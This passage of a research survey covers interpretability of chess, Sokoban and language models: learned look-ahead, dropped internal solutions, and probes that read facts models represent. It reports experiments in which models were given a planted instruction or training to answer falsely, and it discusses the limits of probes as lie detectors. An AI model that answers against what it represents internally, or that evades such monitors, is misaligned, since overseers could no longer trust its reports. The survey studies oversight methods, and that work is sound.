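In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied this variation by sorting puzzles according to which squares the moves land on. Each new target square gets the next number, so the example is a "112" puzzle: knight to g6 (1), pawn takes on g6 (1), rook to h4 (2).

| Type | What happens | Heads with a strong effect when patched |
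|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent captures the piece, and the next move goes elsewhere | L12H12 |
| 111 | All three moves land on one square | L11H10 and L11H13 |
| 122 | The opponent moves elsewhere, and the solver captures there | None |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | None |

So L12H12 matters mainly in one type of puzzle. Within that type, it matters most when the line ends in checkmate, so the knight sacrifice is close to an ideal case for it. In longer puzzles, a neighboring head, L12H17, sometimes plays a similar role, mostly where there is no checkmate. No head has a strong effect in the last two rows, which could mean that Leela spreads the work over many heads or that it looks ahead less in those positions.

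The same study found look-ahead beyond the third move. Patching the fifth move's target square has a clear effect in many types of puzzle. Patching the seventh move's target has a small effect, and a probe can barely detect that square, so seven moves is probably near the limit. L12H12 is also involved, and it responds to similar patterns of squares whether they occur early or late in the line. This is some evidence of a reusable procedure, but Cruz concedes that the experiments can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

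Jenner and colleagues' experiments followed only one line of play and did not test whether Leela *compares* lines, which is what they would call search. Jenner did try to test this on a few puzzles with two ways to start a winning sequence, but the team never turned it into a proper experiment. Leela's evaluation of the position stayed high when they disrupted either one alone and dropped when they disrupted both.

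Cruz extended this work to about 600 puzzles in which Leela's move probabilities were split between two first moves. Patching the target square of the third move in one line often raised the probability of the first move in the other, so Leela seems to represent both continuations. But each group had only 36 to 111 puzzles. The two first moves also compete for probability, so damaging one line will tend to help the other even if Leela never compares their outcomes.

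In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) examined a newer Leela network more fully. They trained substitutes for the network's layers that break its computation down into features, many of which correspond to recognizable chess facts. For example, one feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. In a position where White could mate at once by taking a pawn on h7, the researchers copied this feature onto h7, and the network's probability for the mating move fell from 29% to 9%.

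Lin and colleagues then compared the 100 most influential features for each of Leela's top two moves in each position. On average the two sets overlapped by only 7%, and by under 2% when Leela was confident. This suggests the network assesses candidate moves largely side by side, rather than stepping through them in one shared process. They also found look-ahead in one position, with a more complete chain of steps than Jenner's team had found.

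Nobody has yet extracted the whole algorithm, though. Jenner described two possibilities to Filan, both consistent with the 2024 experiments. Leela might start from a promising checkmate and find moves that would prepare it, or it might go through its available moves and evaluate each by its best follow-up.

### From look-ahead to planning toward a goal

Jenner and colleagues call their result an "existence proof" of learned look-ahead in a network that nobody had trained as a demonstration. The result matters for the worry about learned optimization because it shows that training can produce one of the ingredients. It doesn't show the others, since the researchers did not establish that Leela searches over options and did not look for an objective.

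Leela's training may also have favored look-ahead unusually strongly, because its developers taught it to predict the results of searches that used an earlier version of the network. Even when the look-ahead algorithm works, it may not decide the move. Jenner's team kept only puzzles that Leela gets right, but Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found the same signs of look-ahead in puzzles where Leela overrides a correct solution.

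Worry about AI systems that plan internally partly motivated the project, and a general method for detecting such planning would be useful. In hindsight, though, Jenner thought the project's effect on existential risk was "probably not that amazing". The team had defined look-ahead by what they could show, not by working out which kinds of planning would be dangerous, and chess gives unusually clean results.

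Networks that play Sokoban come closer to the full concept. In this puzzle game, an agent pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a search algorithm to imitate. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them. Using probes, they could read from the network, square by square, where the agent would walk and which way it would push each box. In some levels, the network appeared to plan along a promising route, run into a problem and change the plan.

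Bush and colleagues also ran the kind of experiment that is missing for Leela. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probes' directions to the activations to encode the long route. When they did this in the last layer, the agent walked the long way in 98.8% of cases and pushed a box the long way in 80.6%. Adding random directions of similar size had the same effect in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases, respectively.

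Researchers also understand how this network builds its plans better than they do for Leela. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that a similar network represents its actions about 50 steps in advance. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced much of the procedure in the weights. Certain channels each stand for a direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will move that way. The weights extend these paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the other. Wiping the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6 percentage points,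 compared with 10.5 points for the other 37 channels.

Taufeeque and colleagues state outright that agentic learned optimizers exist, and that this network is one. Their case rests partly on treating the strength of a path as the network's own measure of value. That measure differs from the written objective, which subtracts 0.1 for every step, because path strength does not reflect length. The network usually takes the shorter path only because shorter paths connect first, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take a longer one. The mismatch is harmless, but it is a real example of the gap Hubinger and colleagues described. The main doubt is whether path strength amounts to an explicitly represented objective. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a learned value function when they argue that the network is an optimizer, but elsewhere they say only that it resembles a value function,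 and they list several differences.

Language models are closer to what Jenner cares about, and the evidence in them is for a looser kind of planning. For *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, as it completed a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing them changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When the researchers injected a different word at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, though their tools may have missed some.

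Later research suggests that this kind of planning is common but shallow. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that simpler interventions can change the planned rhyme, or the answer to a question, in many language models. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter test, under which a model plans only if one representation causes both the later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models pass in simple cases, as when a representation of "accountant" makes the model write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, models often settle on a rhyme early, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. These tests cover only a single pass through the network, so they don't count plans that a model writes out in its reasoning before it answers.

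## Decoding what a network represents but does not output

In thousands of chess puzzles, Leela computes the correct solution internally, but a later step discards it. A developer who monitors only an AI system's outputs can therefore miss such a conclusion, while one who monitors only its internals can wrongly expect the system to act on it.

### Solutions that Leela drops

Sandmann and colleagues found these puzzles with the *logit lens*, a technique that the blogger nostalgebraist introduced for language models in 2020. After a transformer's last layer, an output stage turns the residual stream into probabilities. The logit lens feeds the residual stream from an earlier layer into that output stage, as if the remaining layers had added nothing. For Leela, this shows which move the network would choose if it stopped there. (Leela also rescales the residual stream within every layer, so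 the researchers zeroed what the later layers add but kept the rescaling.)

The resulting moves are recognizable as chess play. When the researchers had the layers play one another, the first layer earned a rating of 609, the second-to-last 1670 and the full network 2268. In one puzzle, the top move was a capture in early layers, a check in a middle layer, and the winning knight sacrifice only in the final output.

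In other puzzles, a middle layer has the solution but the final output does not. An earlier version of the paper, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2025), had already reported such cases, which Sandmann and colleagues now call *forgotten puzzles*. To see whether look-ahead fails in them, the researchers applied the filters of the 2024 study but kept forgotten puzzles instead of solved ones. They found 8,648, compared with 23,601 solved puzzles. Leela also had to give each of the solver's later moves at least 50% probability once the earlier moves had been played, so it could evidently follow the winning line. That line involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and Leela usually plays a quiet move instead.

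Leela showed the same signs of look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles. The third move's target square again had an outsized effect, as did the single attention entry in L12H12. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Probes on a randomly initialized network also did worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the positions themselves may explain some of the gap. Look-ahead contributed to the solutions that Leela dropped. Among forgotten puzzles where patching showed look-ahead and the right move still ranked first one layer before the end, zeroing the L12H12 entry removed that move from first place in 29.9% of cases.

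Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play overrides the solution. They measured it with formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, that score things like king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated how much its preferred moves would change each score on average:

Preference for a concept = Σ (probability of move *m*) × (change in the concept's score after *m*)

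Early and middle layers favored attack, while late layers increasingly favored protecting Leela's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. The researchers then *steered* the network, adding a fixed vector to its activations so that it put less weight on the opponent's threats. Steering in layer 13 recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

This is good evidence that caution contributes to the mistakes, but it may overstate how much. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same steering and failed 129 that it had solved without it. The gains included 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so steering does more than uncover solutions Leela had already found. Puzzles also reward sacrifices far more often than ordinary games do, so a push toward aggression might help whatever caused the original mistake. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they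 can't say how the network implements its caution, that they ran their causal tests on only one network, and that Stockfish's formulas are stand-ins for whatever Leela represents.

Leela's training objective doesn't explain these mistakes. Leela learned to predict the results of a search, and when the researchers ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it ranked the right move first in 99.4% of them. Such positions were probably missing from Leela's training. Leela presumably learned to prefer safe moves because they work in ordinary games, and it carries that preference over to positions where they don't.

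This replicates the 2024 study's finding on positions that the study had left out. It also limits what one can conclude from finding look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues described representations of future moves as "crucial for its final output in certain board states", but in the forgotten puzzles the same mechanism makes the right move more likely without settling the choice, so predicting Leela's move from its look-ahead alone would give the wrong answer in all 8,648.

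### Reading facts out of a language model

Language models can also hold correct information but give a wrong answer. In *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, a UC Berkeley study, Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) tried to read what a model had taken in from a text, so that an overseer could compare it with the model's answers.

Suppose the text is "Laura lives in Italy. Kevin lives in Japan." The method first applies a separate probe for each kind of thing to the activations at every word. The name probe finds Laura and Kevin, and the country probe finds Italy and Japan. The method must then work out who lives where.

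Earlier research had found that language models mark words that belong together with a shared signal. To locate this signal, Feng and colleagues first moved the two people's signals to their midpoint, which left the model unable to tell who lived where. They then computed which pair of small changes, *x* to the activations at the names and *y* to those at the countries, would do most to restore the right answers. This means finding the directions in which the mixed second derivatives of the model's accuracy with respect to *x* and *y* are largest. Fifty directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, were enough. When the researchers exchanged this part of the activations between two people, the model answered as if the two had swapped countries, which shows that it uses the signal.

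To match names with countries, the method finds the components of each word's activations along these directions, then takes a weighted dot product for each name-country pair. With two equally weighted directions, the components might be (3, 0) for Laura, (0, 3) for Kevin, (2, 1) for Italy and (1, 2) for Japan. Italy scores 6 with Laura and 3 with Kevin, while Japan scores 3 with Laura and 6 with Kevin. The method therefore outputs two propositions, LivesIn(Laura, Italy) and LivesIn(Kevin, Japan).

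Feng and colleagues tested this on texts that each contained six facts about two people, and compared the probes with asking the model directly. In the table, overlap is the number of facts that appear in both the decoded list and the true list, divided by the number that appear in either.

| Text | Overlap, asking | Overlap, probes | All six right, asking | All six right, probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
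| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 | 100% | 97% |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 | 93% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 | 40% | 26% |
| Short stories with a planted instruction to answer falsely | 0.48 | 0.90 | 4% | 55% |
| Stories in Spanish, model trained to answer falsely in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0% | 9% |

When nothing interferes with the model's answers, asking the model works at least as well as using the probes. In the last two rows, the answers become unreliable, while the planted instruction affects the probes little and the false training affects them more. In a third test, on people whose gender did not fit the stereotype for their occupation, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased. Feng and colleagues infer that stereotypes affect both how the model connects facts internally and how it answers questions about them.

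All the facts in these tests were stated in the text, where a person could have checked them. An overseer would be more interested in what a model has concluded for itself or intends to do, and this study doesn't show that probes can read that. The vocabulary was also limited to 60 names, 16 countries, 41 foods and 14 occupations. With three people, the similarity score no longer clearly separated the second from the third. Unusual word order also caused errors. When a text introduced two people and then said where "the latter" lived before saying where "the former" did, the probes got both countries right only 44% of the time, compared with 25% for random matching.

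Later work supports the general idea but suggests that one shared signal is too simple an explanation. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) used longer texts that gave several facts about each person. It found that models arrange these facts in a rough grid, with one direction for the person and another for the type of fact, and that moving an activation across the grid changes the answer. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that models often retrieve a fact by its position in a list. This method becomes unreliable in the middle of longer lists, where models combine it with two others. A probe that follows only one of these methods would probably miss some facts.

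Changes over time may be even harder to decode. Feng and colleagues had hoped to extend their approach to them, but *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when a text describes objects moving in and out of boxes, models don't consistently store the overall state in one place, so there may be no complete record for a probe to find.

Some newer methods drop the fixed vocabulary. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes language models trained to answer open-ended questions about activations, and *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes a system that compresses activations into a short list of concepts and uses that list to answer questions. But both are themselves trained networks, so they don't meet Filan's condition for a trusted inspection method.

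### What a reward model has learned

CHAI's main research program needs machines to learn what people want, which raises the question of what they have actually learned. In early work on this at Berkeley, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (Michaud, Gleave and Russell, 2020) examined *reward models*, networks that learn to score situations so that another system can train on the scores. In one environment, an agent earned a reward of 1 for moving onto a goal block, which it then covered. The researchers computed how strongly each pixel affected the reward model's score and found that the score depended almost entirely on the picture after the move. They guessed that the model gave a reward whenever no goal was visible, and confirmed this with handmade pictures. An empty board scored about 1, while reaching one of two goals, which left the other visible, scored about 0.

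This error is the same kind as network A's reliance on red, but it is in the reward itself. With two goals, an agent trained on the faulty reward still did almost as well as one trained on the true reward. But if the environment had contained an object that erased the goals, the agent would have had a reason to seek it out. In the video game Seaquest, the reward model relied mostly on the score display. Michaud and colleagues could see what a reward model responded to, but not whether its errors would make an agent behave badly, and they warned that their methods might give "a false sense of security".

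### Present, used or overridden

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the information a probe reads may simply be left over from earlier processing. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a probe on the model's last layer picked the right answer 74% of the time on questions the model had just got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

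Whether a model uses a piece of information can also depend on the question. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." The model keeps a second, readable copy of Alice's height in its representation of the words about Bob. Changing that copy had almost no effect when the model had to say whether anyone in the list was tall, but the copies mattered when it had to say whether neighbors in the list had opposite traits. A developer who tested only the first question would wrongly conclude that the model never uses the copy.

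This is a problem for using probes as lie detectors. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a truthfulness probe by breaking the model's activations down into features. Only about 12% of the features the probe weighted most heavily were also among those to which the model's true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Removing features from this shared group flipped up to 27% of the answers, while removing the same number of features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6%.

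A network can also use information that a probe reads poorly. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a network that counts objects in pictures. In its middle layers, patching the activations at an object's location could change the network's count, though a probe read the count poorly from those activations. In the last layers, a probe succeeded more than 90% of the time, but patching no longer had any effect. So a developer can't conclude that a network lacks an unwanted computation just because a probe fails to find it.

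An intervention can prove that a network uses some information without showing what the network will do. In one forgotten puzzle, Leela could force checkmate in two moves. Zeroing the single entry in L12H12 lowered the winning move's probability from 5.8% to 1.0%, so Leela was using its look-ahead. But it gave a different move a higher probability both before and after the intervention.
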